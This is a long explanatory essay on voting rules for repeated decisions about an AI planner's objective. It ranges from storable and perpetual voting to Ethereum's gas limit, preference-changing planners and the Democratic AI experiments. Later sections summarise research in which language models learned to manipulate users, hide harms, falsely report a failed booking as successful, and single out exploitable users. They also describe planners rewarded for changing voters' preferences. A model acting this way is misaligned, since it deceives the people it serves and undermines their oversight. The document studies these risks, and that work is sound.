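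The budget forces a few lies. Someone who happens to care strongly about the first option 30 times in 100 has to misreport at least five of those cases. With K decisions, the share of forced lies is roughly proportional to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many decisions. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the 2007 paper's definition of near-honesty, and the theorem holds with the looser bound.

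Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem also covers decisions that people make one after another, if there are enough similar decisions, people care nearly as much about later rounds as earlier ones, and the designer knows how often each kind of preference occurs. This does not contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns a single decision.

### Saving votes

Storable votes also make people give something up for influence, but the designer does not have to set a budget for each kind of report. *Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) describes a committee that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each member receives one vote per meeting and can cast it or save it. At each meeting, the side with more votes wins.

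In a simple case, two members have two meetings left, and the strength of each member's preference is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At the last meeting, both cast all their remaining votes. At the first, each should cast their vote if the strength is at least ½ and otherwise save it. A member who casts at the first meeting gets their way there seven times in eight, compared with five times in eight for a member who saves. Compared with tossing a coin at both meetings, ordinary voting gives each member an expected gain of 0.25, and storable votes raise this to about 0.28.

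Casella proves that storable votes raise expected welfare in a two-member committee, regardless of how many meetings it holds. There are counterexamples for larger committees, but her analysis suggests that welfare should still rise if the committee is large enough, preferences are not too polarised or the series of meetings is long.

People can benefit from storable votes without working out the exact equilibrium. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) found that laboratory participants cast more votes on decisions they cared more about, though not in the amounts the theory predicted. The total benefit was still very close to the prediction.

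Saved votes can also help a permanent minority. Suppose the eleven voters choose between U and N every round. With ordinary voting, B loses by 7 to 4 each time. If B's members save their first votes, they have eight in the second round and beat the seven from A and C. B can win every other round this way, provided that A and C never save. If A and C do save, B has to guess when they will use their extra votes. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) finds that minorities can win occasionally by concentrating their votes, potentially without lowering total welfare.

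### More weight for those who lost

B's members could win more often without planning when to spend their votes if the voting rule gave extra weight to people who had lost before. This is the idea behind perpetual voting. Voters approve one or more options each round, and the option whose supporters have the most weight wins. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, compare several ways of setting the weights for n voters:

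| Rule | A voter's weight | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetual PAV | 1/(number of past wins + 1) | Groups with fixed preferences win in proportion to their size |
| Perpetual Reset | Rises by 1 after a loss, returns to 1 after a win | Nobody loses 2n − 2 times in a row |
| Perpetual Consensus | Rises by 1 each round, but the winner's supporters share a cost of n | Proportional shares and a limit on losing streaks |

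Perpetual Consensus also has the property that adding a decision on which everyone agrees does not affect the others. Lackner and Maly show that a rule whose weights depend only on the number of wins, or only on the number of losses, can have at most one of these three properties. Perpetual PAV, for example, allows losing streaks of any length after a long run of wins.

Suppose each of the eleven voters approves only their favourite objective, and everyone starts with a weight of 1. Under Perpetual Consensus, U wins the first round with a total of 5. Each member of A then gains 1 and loses 11/5, which leaves −0.2, while everyone else rises to 2. Only positive weights count, so N wins the second round by 8 to E's 4. The winners over eleven rounds are U, N, E, U, N, U, N, U, E, N, U. U wins five times, N four times and E twice, which matches the proportional shares described earlier without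 anyone fixing a timetable. Every weight is then back to 1.

All these rules assume that everybody votes. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, studied what happens when some people miss rounds. Losing streaks grew longer, influence became less equal, and groups were less likely to win their proportional share. The researchers then trained a separate program to predict each absent person's approvals and vote on their behalf. In most cases, this brought the results close to those with full turnout.

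### Free-riding

If a voting rule gives more weight to people who lost earlier votes, voters have a reason to pretend to lose. A voter can free-ride by opposing an option they like when it will win without their support, so that the rule gives them more weight later.

Suppose the eleven voters first decide whether the planner must publish its rules in advance, and all of them want it to. They then choose an objective under Perpetual PAV. If everyone votes honestly, all weights fall to ½ after the first decision, and U beats N by 2.5 to 2. If two members of B instead vote against publication, it still passes by 9 to 2, but those two keep a weight of 1. N then beats U by 3 to 2.5, and each member of B gets a utility of 6 instead of 1.

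Others can use the same trick. If all the members of A and B vote against publication, it fails 9 to 2, even though everyone wanted it.

Perpetual Consensus ignores unanimous decisions, but this does not solve the problem, because a single free-rider makes the decision look controversial. If one member of B votes against publication, their weight rises to 2 and everyone else's falls to 0.9. N then beats U by 4.7 to 4.5.

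In *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023) study two large families of voting rules, including versions that decide all issues together and versions that decide one issue at a time. They prove that voters can manipulate every rule in both families by free-riding, except the rule that picks the option with the most approvals on each issue. That rule ignores who lost before, so it does not help a persistent minority.

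Free-riding can leave a voter worse off. In one example, five people make five decisions under a rule designed to help whoever has the fewest wins. One voter free-rides on the second decision. They win the third because of the extra consideration this gets them, but lose the fourth and fifth, both of which they would have won by voting honestly. They end up with two wins instead of three.

To avoid this, a free-rider has to predict later ballots. Even with full information, working out whether free-riding will benefit the voter is NP-hard for many rules that decide one issue at a time. In simulations, Lackner and colleagues found that free-riders gained more often than they lost, but the risk of losing was significant. The calculation is easy in the publication example, which has three objectives and one more round to consider.

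### When one round changes the next

The rules described so far mostly treat each round as a separate decision. But when a planner manages an orchard or an economy, its actions in one round change the conditions in the next, and voters may choose an objective because of that effect.

Suppose there are two rounds, and everyone expects U to win the second. If the planner maximises the sum of utilities in the first round, it strips the orchard, and everyone's utility in the second round falls to a quarter of what it would have been. N and E leave the orchard intact. The table shows utilities summed over both rounds.

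| First-round objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 12 + 3 = 15 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| N | 6 + 12 = 18 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| E | 4 + 12 = 16 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 + 4 = 9 |

A's members now want N in the first round, and N beats U by 11 to 0 and E by 9 to 2, so the cycle has disappeared. A's members vote for N because they want a full orchard for the round in which the planner maximises the sum, not because they now care about maximising the product. If the designer took N's victory as lasting support for the product and cancelled the second vote, A's members would get the opposite of what they were voting for.

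*Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh, 2023) distinguishes two ways in which earlier decisions can affect later ones. An earlier decision can change the available options, as when a town can build a project only once, or change what people want, as when nobody wants to eat at the same restaurant twice in a row. A planner's decisions can have both effects.

Either effect undermines the guarantee for budgeted reports, which requires preferences to be independent between decisions and utilities to add up across them. Suppose a voter in the earlier two-person example cares weakly about this round's decision and strongly about the next, but winning this round would also improve the orchard, which is worth another 1.5 to them later. Swapping the two reports gains them ¼ × 2.5 = 0.625 and loses them ¼ × 2 = 0.5, so they report their weak preference as the strong one.

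If the designer let voters count the future benefit as part of their preference, how much they care in each round would depend on earlier decisions. The designer could then no longer set a budget from fixed, independent frequencies. After a bad harvest, for example, everyone might care strongly at once, including some who had already used up their strong reports.

Preferences that never change also cause problems. If the designer thought that each voter was equally likely to have the preferences of group A, B or C in any round, a permanent member of A would have to claim B's or C's preferences two-thirds of the time.

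Storable votes have a similar limitation. Casella assumes that the strength of a member's preference in one round is independent of its strength in the next, and concedes that this is not ideal for her main example, a central bank that sets interest rates. If a decision could destroy the orchard for good, nobody would have much reason to save a vote for later. Members with equal stocks of votes would cast them all, so the result would be the same as in an ordinary majority vote.

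Perpetual Reset's limit on losing streaks still holds, because it applies to every possible sequence of ballots. But every win counts the same, whatever it is worth. If U wins first and strips the orchard, a win for N in the second round gives each member of B only 1.5. The rule records one win for A and one for B, although A's members got 12 each. Freeman and colleagues' weights would reflect this difference, because they depend on accumulated utility. But they would not prevent the damage, because the method doesn't account for how each choice affects later rounds.

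### Limits on each step

A designer can make repeated votes less disruptive by limiting how far the rules may move each round, as the limit D does in Social Environment Design. Suppose the planner can move only a third of the way towards the rules for the new objective, and utilities change in proportion. If the voters keep going round the cycle, A's utility eventually varies between about 6.6 and 8.4, instead of between 4 and 12. A's long-run average is still 7.33, and the other groups' averages don't change either.

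Limiting how far each vote can move the planner can also stop a cycle. On the scale for η, the weight on the sum, N lies between E and U. If each vote can move the planner only to a neighbouring position, N replaces E by 9 to 2, and then U replaces N by 7 to 4. E would beat U by 6 to 5 in a direct vote, but the planner can reach E only through N, which loses to U. The planner therefore stays at U.

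The result depends on which rules the designer treats as neighbours. If U were in the middle, the planner would stay at E, and if E were in the middle, it would stay at N. There may be no obvious way to measure the distance between tax schedules with seven brackets. Limits also slow necessary changes, such as a sharp rise in the tax on picking apples when the orchard is close to collapse.

### Ethereum's gas limit

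For years, the Ethereum blockchain has adjusted its block gas limit in small steps. Gas is a unit of computing work, and the limit caps the total in each block of transactions. A higher limit lets the network process more transactions but puts more strain on the computers that check them. Validators, who deposit money for the right to help run the network, take turns proposing blocks, and each proposer can move the limit slightly.

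The Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Specification* sets the adjustment factor at 1,024 and the minimum gas limit at 5,000. A proposer can therefore raise or lower the previous block's limit by at most just under 0.1%. In the foundation's more recent code, a block that breaks either rule is invalid.

Validators normally choose a target in their software, which moves the limit towards it whenever they propose a block. The limit therefore drifts towards the median target, weighted by how often each validator proposes. This discourages exaggeration, as a median vote does. A validator who wants a limit of 60 million gains nothing by setting a target of 100 million. While the limit is below 60 million, both targets raise it by the largest permitted step, and once it passes 60 million, the false target keeps raising it beyond what the validator wants.

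Small steps add up quickly. If every proposer supports an increase, the limit can go from 45 million to 60 million in about 295 blocks, or roughly an hour at one block every 12 seconds. If 60% of proposers push the limit up and 40% push it down, the same increase takes about five hours.

Ethereum's block gas limit rose to 60 million on 25 November 2025. According to The Block's *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M*, the increase came after more than half of the validators had signalled support, and the limit had doubled within a year. In *EIP-7935*, Gold, Jayanthi and colleagues had proposed making 60 million the default in validators' software, with increases to follow in stages after testing.

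The next planned increase is much larger. *Soldøgn Interop Recap* (Beiko, 2026) reports that core contributors agreed on a gas limit of at least 200 million after the Glamsterdam upgrade. The Defiant's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Enters Final Devnet Phase With 200M Gas-Limit Target* describes this as roughly triple the current capacity. But on 22 October 2026, the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* said that the upgrade had been postponed on Hoodi, a test network, along with a planned trial of the 200 million limit. *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that developers wanted to investigate one of the upgrade's components, and that the upgrade had no date on the main network.

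The step limit would hardly have slowed this increase. If all proposers agreed, they could raise the gas limit from 60 million to 200 million in about 1,230 blocks, or just over four hours. The increase takes longer because engineers spend months testing whether the network can cope before developers recommend a new target. *Gas limit increase*, a technical note, explains that validators should ideally check each new block within four seconds, and that a higher limit can make checking slower.

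Those recommendations give developers a good deal of influence. A draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal would publish a schedule of recommended limits, which validators' software would follow unless its operator chose another value. The network would still enforce only the 1/1,024 rule. Validators who never change the default would in effect vote for the recommended limits, and people who only use the network have no vote.

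The length of a round matters as much as the size of a step for a learning planner too. Capping tax changes at 5 percentage points per round would protect workers if each round lasted a year. But if a round lasted an hour, the planner could raise a tax from 20% to 50% before anyone had time to change jobs.

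## When the planner's choices change what voters want

A planner's choices can change both the orchard and what voters want. People may get used to a tax, come to resent it, or change their minds after a campaign. Most of the voting rules described so far take people's preferences in each round as given. *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (Parkes and Procaccia, 2013) instead models preferences that each decision can alter.

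### Preference profiles as states

Parkes and Procaccia use a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game, as described earlier, with a single decision-maker that sees the whole state. In their social choice Markov decision process, each state is a preference profile and each action chooses one alternative. After every choice, each voter's ranking may change, with probabilities that depend on the voter's current ranking and the alternative chosen.

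A fixed policy takes the same action whenever it meets the same state. Here, that means it assigns one alternative to every profile, so it is a social choice function. If s is the current profile, the value of the best policy is

V(s) = max over x of [R(s, x) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, x) V(s′)].

R(s, x) is the reward for choosing x now. The sum is the expected value of the preferences that people will hold afterwards.

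Suppose the planner earns 1 in each round in which it picks an alternative that everyone ranks first. Half the voters rank a > b > c and half rank b > a > c. Choosing a or b changes nobody's mind, but choosing c once turns everyone to a for good. If γ is 0.9, choosing c first and a from then on is worth

0 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

The designer rewarded consensus, but a policy that respects the voters' current preferences earns 0, because they never agree on a first choice. The best policy produces consensus by changing what the voters want, and it begins with the alternative that every voter likes least.

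Parkes and Procaccia would prevent this by requiring the policy to be Pareto optimal in every state. Since everyone prefers a to c, the planner may not choose c. It must choose a or b, so nobody's preferences change and its total reward is 0. Weaker requirements would still allow c. Unanimity applies only when all voters share a first choice, and Condorcet consistency only when one alternative beats every other by majority. Neither condition holds while the voters are evenly split.

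### Whether a unanimous objection should be decisive

Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, argue that Pareto optimality in every state is "not compelling" for a planner that pursues long-run welfare, because an unpopular choice may lead to much better rounds later. They apply the axioms to the reward instead of the policy. If the reward respects unanimous preferences, satisfies independence, treats voters alike and depends only on gains and losses that are comparable between voters, it must rank the alternatives in each round by the sum of current utilities. A planner that maximises this reward over time may still choose something that everyone currently dislikes.

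How convincing this reply is depends on what c is. Suppose c closes the orchard for a season, after which the trees recover and everyone does best under a. Voters who judge each option by this season's harvest would rank c last, but closing the orchard might be wise. Now suppose c is a season of propaganda in favour of a. The rankings and rewards could be the same. The model represents only preferences, so it doesn't show whether c improved voters' circumstances or changed their minds, and the Pareto requirement rules out c in both cases.

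Voters who looked ahead could choose the closure themselves, as A's members chose N to protect the orchard in the earlier two-round example. Their rankings would then reflect the later harvests, so the Pareto requirement would no longer prevent the closure. Looking ahead helps less with propaganda, because a supporter of b who expects to become a supporter of a still has to decide which opinion should count.

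Kulkarni and Neth's axioms also leave open how much the planner should sacrifice now for later gains. They fix only the order of the alternatives within a round, so the reward could be the sum of utilities or the square root of that sum. For example, one policy might produce total utilities of 10 and 10 over two rounds, and another 0 and 25. Without discounting, the second policy earns more reward if the planner uses the sum (25 to 20), but the first earns more if it uses the square root (about 6.3 to 5).

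### Which constraints a planner can compute

With three alternatives, eleven voters can produce 6¹¹ profiles, or about 363 million. Parkes and Procaccia reduce this number by grouping voters who change their minds with the same probabilities into types. The planner then needs to know only how many voters of each type hold each ranking. If all eleven voters are of one type, there are 4,368 possible states.

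Pareto optimality, unanimity and Condorcet consistency are local constraints: each limits what the planner may choose in a state, regardless of its choices in other states. The planner can delete the forbidden actions and solve the smaller problem as usual. This takes time polynomial in the number of voters if the numbers of alternatives and types are fixed and the reward does not depend on which voter holds which ranking. The computation can still be impractical, because even with one type and three alternatives, 1,000 voters produce about 8.5 trillion states.

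Two other constraints link different states. Every alternative must win in some profile, and no voter may be a dictator. Parkes and Procaccia can also impose either one in polynomial time under the same assumptions, but the resulting policy is optimal only for a given starting profile. Dictatorship is easy to exclude if every type has at least two members, because a policy that ignores which of two voters cast which ballot cannot always follow one of them.

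These guarantees cover all profiles, including ones that never occur, so a policy could satisfy the ban on dictators while following the same voter in every profile the group reaches. Parkes and Procaccia leave open how to ban dictatorship within the reachable profiles alone, and how to impose other constraints that link states, such as monotonicity. They also assume that the designer knows how each type's preferences respond to each choice. For a tax planner, learning those responses could be harder than solving the decision process.

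### Borda as a method of persuasion

*A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability* (Boutilier and Procaccia, 2012) uses the same model to reinterpret familiar voting rules. The planner receives a reward of 1 for each voter whose current first choice it picks. Voters who ranked the chosen alternative lower may then move it to the top of their rankings.

Suppose the eleven voters choose among U, N and E, and γ is 0.9. In each round, a voter who ranks the chosen alternative second has a 4/9 chance of moving it to first place, and a voter who ranks it last has a 1/6 chance. If p is this chance, the reward the planner expects to lose before the voter comes round is L, where

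L = 1 + γ(1 − p)L.

The loss is 2 for each voter who ranks the alternative second and 4 for each who ranks it last. If everyone agreed from the start, the planner would earn 11/(1 − 0.9) = 110.

| Choice in every round | Voters ranking it first, second, last | Expected loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 5, 2, 4 | 20 | 90 |
| N | 4, 5, 2 | 18 | 92 |
| E | 2, 4, 5 | 28 | 82 |

The planner chooses N, the Borda winner. If every voter came to rank the choice first after a single round, the planner would lose 1 for each voter who did not already do so, and it would choose the plurality winner, U. Boutilier and Procaccia prove that, if later rounds count for enough, every rule in a wide class of voting rules matches the optimal policies of some process like this one. The class includes every rule that picks the alternative closest to being everyone's first choice, by a suitable measure of distance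 between rankings.

They chose the probabilities to fit each rule and call the result a proof of concept, so it is not evidence that real voters change their minds this way. It does show that the same winner can have two different justifications. Borda may select N as a compromise between the voters' preferences, or because N is the easiest objective to convert them to. In the second case, the planner counts a converted member of A as fully satisfied with N, although N gave that person half as much utility as U before the conversion.

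### Which self should judge

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues study the problem for one person whose preferences, beliefs or emotions an AI system can change. They give the person a different reward function in each state of mind, so the designer must decide which function to use to evaluate each action. They suggest extending the model to groups, and cite Parkes and Procaccia's work as a starting point.

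The example of the voters who were split between a and b shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose the planner's reward in each round is now the share of voters whose first choice it picks. Always choosing a is worth 5, because half the voters are satisfied in every round. Choosing c once and then always a is worth 9 if voters judge each round by their preferences at the time, but only 4.5 if they judge every round by their original preferences. The table applies Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives to this case.

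| Objective | Who judges | Planner's choice | Incentive to influence people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each round's self | c, then a | Make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The last self, for all rounds | c, then a | Win people over, whatever they thought before |
| Initial reward | The first self, for all rounds | a or b | Keep people as they were, or change them if their first goals require it |
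| Natural shifts | The selves people would have had without the planner | a or b | Change people only where those selves favour the results |
| Constrained real-time | Each round's self, with no influence allowed | a or b | None, but the planner may be able to do very little |
| Myopic | The current self, for this round only | a or b | Use only influence that pays at once |
| Privileged | One self that the designer selects | That self's favourite | Serve that self, even if people move away from it |
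| ParetoUD | Every self a person could become | a, if inaction means keeping a | Use only influence that leaves no self worse off than inaction would |

Voting arrangements can resemble several of these objectives. Holding one vote and keeping the result forever is close to using the initial reward. Voting each round on the current rules is closer to using the real-time reward. If people vote at the end of a term on whether to keep the planner, they judge the whole term by what they want at the end, as under the final reward.

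None of the eight is safe in every case. The initial reward looks safest against manipulation, since changing what people want does not change how the planner is scored. But Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet and would hate the life once he had it. A planner that follows his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. ParetoUD would avoid harming any of his selves, earlier or later, but in many cases only inaction meets its standard. For a planner that sets taxes, it is also unclear what inaction means, because leaving the old taxes in place affects people too.

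### How far ahead the planner looks

In the example with the real-time reward, choosing c once and a from then on is worth γ/(1 − γ), while always choosing a is worth 0.5/(1 − γ). The planner therefore chooses c only if γ is above 0.5. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can change permanently from one reward function to another. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a planner that looks far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change.

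Shortening the horizon doesn't always help. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises a user's reward today but reduces their trust in later recommendations. A system that maximizes only today's reward chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. A tax planner with a short horizon might similarly spend the reserves on popular payments just before it measures welfare.

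### Three planners compared

The planner in *Social Environment Design* maximises only the current round's objective, so it gains nothing by making the next vote easier to satisfy. It may still gain by changing voters' preferences before the round ends, depending on how the designer measures success.

Suppose each of seven participants in the apple-picking game collects 7 apples, and everyone can see everyone else. Their rewards add up to 49 if they are completely selfish, but to 343 if they are completely unselfish, because each is then rewarded for all 49 apples. A planner that maximises the sum of these rewards could multiply its score by seven by making selfish people completely unselfish, even if they collected no more apples. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by basing the objective on apples collected. They also keep selfishness fixed during training, and leave it to future work to study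 preferences that respond to the planner's performance.

A planner that adds up its scores over many rounds has a further reason to shape preferences, because it gains when people vote for objectives on which it scores highly. In the payoff table, it scores 72 when the eleven voters choose the sum, 4 when they choose the minimum and about 91 million when they choose the product. The sum would beat the product by 7 to 4, but the planner could reverse that result by getting two voters to switch. Its total score would rise even if it sacrificed nearly all of the current round's welfare to do so.

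The designer could express each score as a share of the best attainable result. A perfect planner would then score 1 whichever objective won, so it would have no reason to prefer one vote to another. But a planner that was better at maximising the sum than the minimum would still score higher if people stopped voting for the minimum.

A planner rewarded for votes, like the one in the Democratic AI experiments, has an incentive to influence voters even if it optimizes for only one round. It can win their votes by setting better rules or by changing what they want or believe before they vote. A planner that only sets a tax rate has fewer ways to persuade voters than one that also explains its decisions.

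In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users in conversations of only one or two exchanges. In one setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, and tended to give better ratings later if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. In another setting, it learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. A planner rewarded with votes could also gain by changing what people choose to do, as in the first setting, or by relying on their not knowing the facts, as in the second.

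When only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful advice, the model also learned to identify them from hints about their character, target them, and behave normally with everyone else. An average over all users could easily miss this. Adding safety training reduced the harm only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were designed to be exploitable, so the results do not show how often real people would respond the same way.

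### Planners that are less short-sighted than intended

Training may produce a planner that considers future rounds even when its designer wants it to consider only the current one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with a simple game in which cooperating lowers the current round's reward by ½ and raises the next round's by 1. A learner that maximizes only the current round's reward should never cooperate.

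Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always passed the test. But many failed when the researchers trained a large group of them side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still maximised only its current reward, but those that happened to invest in later rounds did better and were copied. The same thing could happen if a designer trains several planners on one-round objectives and keeps the one with the best record over many rounds, or if voters keep or replace a planner according to its record.

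Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs even without selection, and cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. The learner tended to repeat its actions, so cooperation often followed cooperation, which pays 0, and defection often followed defection, which pays −½. It could therefore attribute the benefit of its previous choice to the current one.

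Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations changed readers' interests. Selecting among recommenders improved their predictions but made those interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so testing a weak planner might not reveal the problem.

The proposed remedy was to rotate learners among copies of the environment, so that a different learner would benefit from any investment. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. It would also be hard to apply to a planner that governs one real population.

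### Hiding preferences from the planner

Social Environment Design allows participants' types to be hidden from the planner. This makes targeted influence harder, but a planner can still learn how to influence participants without observing their preferences directly. In the example with a, b and c, it can learn to choose c just from the rise in its reward in later rounds. Earlier vote results can give it more information.

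*Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) examines a planner that controls the order in which voters see the alternatives, when that order affects how they judge each one. Limited information about the voters' preferences can be enough for the planner to manipulate the result, but it cannot do so safely with no information. Hiding preferences may therefore protect the first vote better than later ones, because by then the planner has seen earlier results.

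### Removing the reward for influence

Another approach lets the planner observe preferences but gives it no credit for changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) illustrates this with an example in which a person on a riverside path blocks an agent's short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The modified agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route.

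For the voters split between a and b, the designer could calculate the reward from the preferences they would have had without the planner. Choosing c would then never lead to a rewarded consensus. The designer would need a good estimate of those preferences, which is difficult once the planner has governed for many rounds. The planner might still change people's minds as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues think it is often better to remove the incentive for influence than to reward a system for keeping preferences fixed, since people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

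Repeated voting keeps a planner's objective from going out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system tied to people's past preferences suits them less as they and their society change. But a new vote records a change in preferences without showing whether the planner caused it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring and governing how AI systems influence the way people form preferences. A designer could, for example, compare the votes of people living under the planner with those of a similar group whose rules stayed the same. A difference would suggest that the planner had influenced people, but not whether it had manipulated them or they had learned from living under its rules.

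## Experiments with planners that face a vote

Researchers have tested parts of the voting loop separately. In one set of experiments, thousands of people voted on rules that a learned planner had designed. In others, language models elected a tax planner, or wrote and voted on laws for a shared fishery. No one voted on the planner's objective in any of these experiments.

### The investment game

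In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner whose reward was the number of votes it won, then tested it on people who played for real money. In each round of the four-player game, one player (the head player) received 10 coins, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players put as many coins as they liked into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and the planner divided it among the four.

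If the planner divides the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4, although the group gains 0.6. Each player therefore does best by keeping everything, but if all four do so, they end up poorer than if they had all contributed.

The researchers compared their planner with three sets of rules written by hand:

- Strict egalitarian rules divide the fund equally.
- Libertarian rules return 1.6 coins for every coin a player puts in.
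- Liberal egalitarian rules divide the fund according to the fraction of their own coins that players put in.

Suppose the head player has 10 coins and puts in 5. The other three players have 4 coins each. Two of them put in everything and the third puts in nothing. The fund grows from 13 coins to 20.8, and the three sets of rules divide it as follows.

| Rules | Head player (5 of 10) | Two generous players (4 of 4) | Last player (0 of 4) |
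|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 5.2 | 5.2 each | 5.2 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 each | 0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 4.2 | 8.3 each | 0 |

Under liberal egalitarian rules, the head player gets back less than they put in and would do better to keep all 10 coins. If they did, the two generous players would get only 6.4 coins each.

A first experiment with 756 people showed similar problems in practice. Contributions fell over time under strict egalitarian rules and rose under libertarian rules, which do nothing to reduce the initial inequality. Under liberal egalitarian rules, the poorer players learned to contribute more, but the head player did not. The head player also contributed less under these rules when the others were poorer.

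### Training on imitation players

Koster and colleagues used data from about 4,000 pilot participants to train neural networks that imitated human players, because training a planner through live games would have taken too long and cost too much. Each network took as input what all four players had contributed and received, and predicted how much one of them would contribute next.

The imitation players also had to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout relative to their endowment, the number of coins they received each round. The researchers therefore set the probability of voting for rules X over rules Y at

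σ(1.4 × (payout under X − payout under Y) / endowment),

where the payouts are totals over ten rounds and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. If the difference in payouts equals one endowment, the probability is 80%. This takes 4 extra coins for a player who receives 4 a round, but 10 for the head player. The planner can therefore win votes more cheaply from the poorer players. But when the others receive 4 coins each, the head player has 45% of the group's coins, so the planner also needs the head player to keep contributing.

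A planner trained to win votes needs an opponent, so the researchers looked for a strong one by holding simulated elections among many sets of rules. The rules varied in how much a player's payout depended on their own contribution and in whether contributions were measured in coins or as fractions of endowments. The planner trained against the winner, liberal egalitarian rules, for 10,000 updates, each based on 2,048 simulated votes.

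The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) reports no Condorcet cycles in the simulated elections. The game made cycles unlikely because three of the four players always had the same endowment and therefore similar interests, and a majority that shares one ranking cannot produce a cycle. The later elections with people could not have revealed a cycle among the hand-written rules, because participants never chose between two of those rules.

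### How people voted

Participants began with ten practice rounds in which the fund was divided equally. They then played ten rounds under the vote-trained planner and ten under a rival, and half of the groups played under the rival first. Participants saw the planners labeled as "referees" A and B. Finally, they voted for the planner they wanted for four more paid rounds.

| Rival | Votes for the vote-trained planner | Share |
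|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rules | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian rules | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian rules | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |
| Planner trained on rational players | 421 of 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 244 voters | 62% |

The participant counts in the published article are inconsistent. It reports 2,508 participants for the three comparisons with hand-written rules, but these comparisons produced 3,260 votes, one per person. It also reports a total of 4,776 for the first three experiments, which is 776 more than the sum of their separate counts. Since 776 people voted in the comparison with strict egalitarian rules, the 2,508 probably excludes them. In the comparison with human referees, the planner's share of the vote is 62.4% in the article and 63.3% in the preprint.

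Against liberal egalitarian rules, the planner got 64.5% of the vote when all endowments were equal and 54.5% under moderate inequality. Under the greatest inequality it got 47.4%, which is not reliably different from half. The researchers' simulations suggested that when the poorer players had only 2 coins each, liberal egalitarian rules were already the best way to win votes, so even a perfectly trained planner could only match them.

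The planner's rules resembled the liberal egalitarian ones, with a harsher penalty for free-riding. It paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. The planner had no memory of earlier rounds, so the researchers could plot its rules as a simple surface and describe them in words.

A planner's behavior can depend heavily on the simulated players used to train it. Koster and colleagues trained a rival planner in the same way and with the same voting formula, but its simulated players were rational: they adjusted their contributions to increase their own returns instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, the rival paid mainly the three poorer players. Real head players soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost, including the poorer players. When endowments were equal, the two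 planners behaved almost identically, and the vote-trained planner got 48% of the vote.

The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They refereed games with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. Unlike the planner, they could remember what each player had done before. But they responded less to contributions than the planner did, and gave too little to poorer players who contributed most of what they had.

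### A vote that sets the odds

A lottery weighted by the players' votes decided which rules applied in the last four rounds, although Koster and colleagues call these votes majoritarian elections. If three of the four players voted for A, the group had a 75% chance of playing under A and a 25% chance of playing under B. Every vote shifted the chances by 25 percentage points, so nobody could gain by voting for the option they liked less.

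With only two options, a majority vote would not have rewarded lying either. The lottery mainly ensured that every vote could affect the outcome, even when the other three group members agreed. With three or more options, drawing a ballot at random would still have given voters no reason to lie, as Gibbard's theorem on lotteries allows, but most other voting rules would have given them one. The experiment therefore provides good evidence of which rules people preferred, but no evidence of how they vote when they could gain by lying.

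The way the researchers counted votes also affected what the planner learned. The planner maximised the total number of votes, so the head player's vote counted as much as anyone else's, even when the other three players already supported it. A planner rewarded for winning majorities would have gained nothing from a fourth vote. Koster and colleagues still warn that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest adding protection for minorities to the planner's objective.

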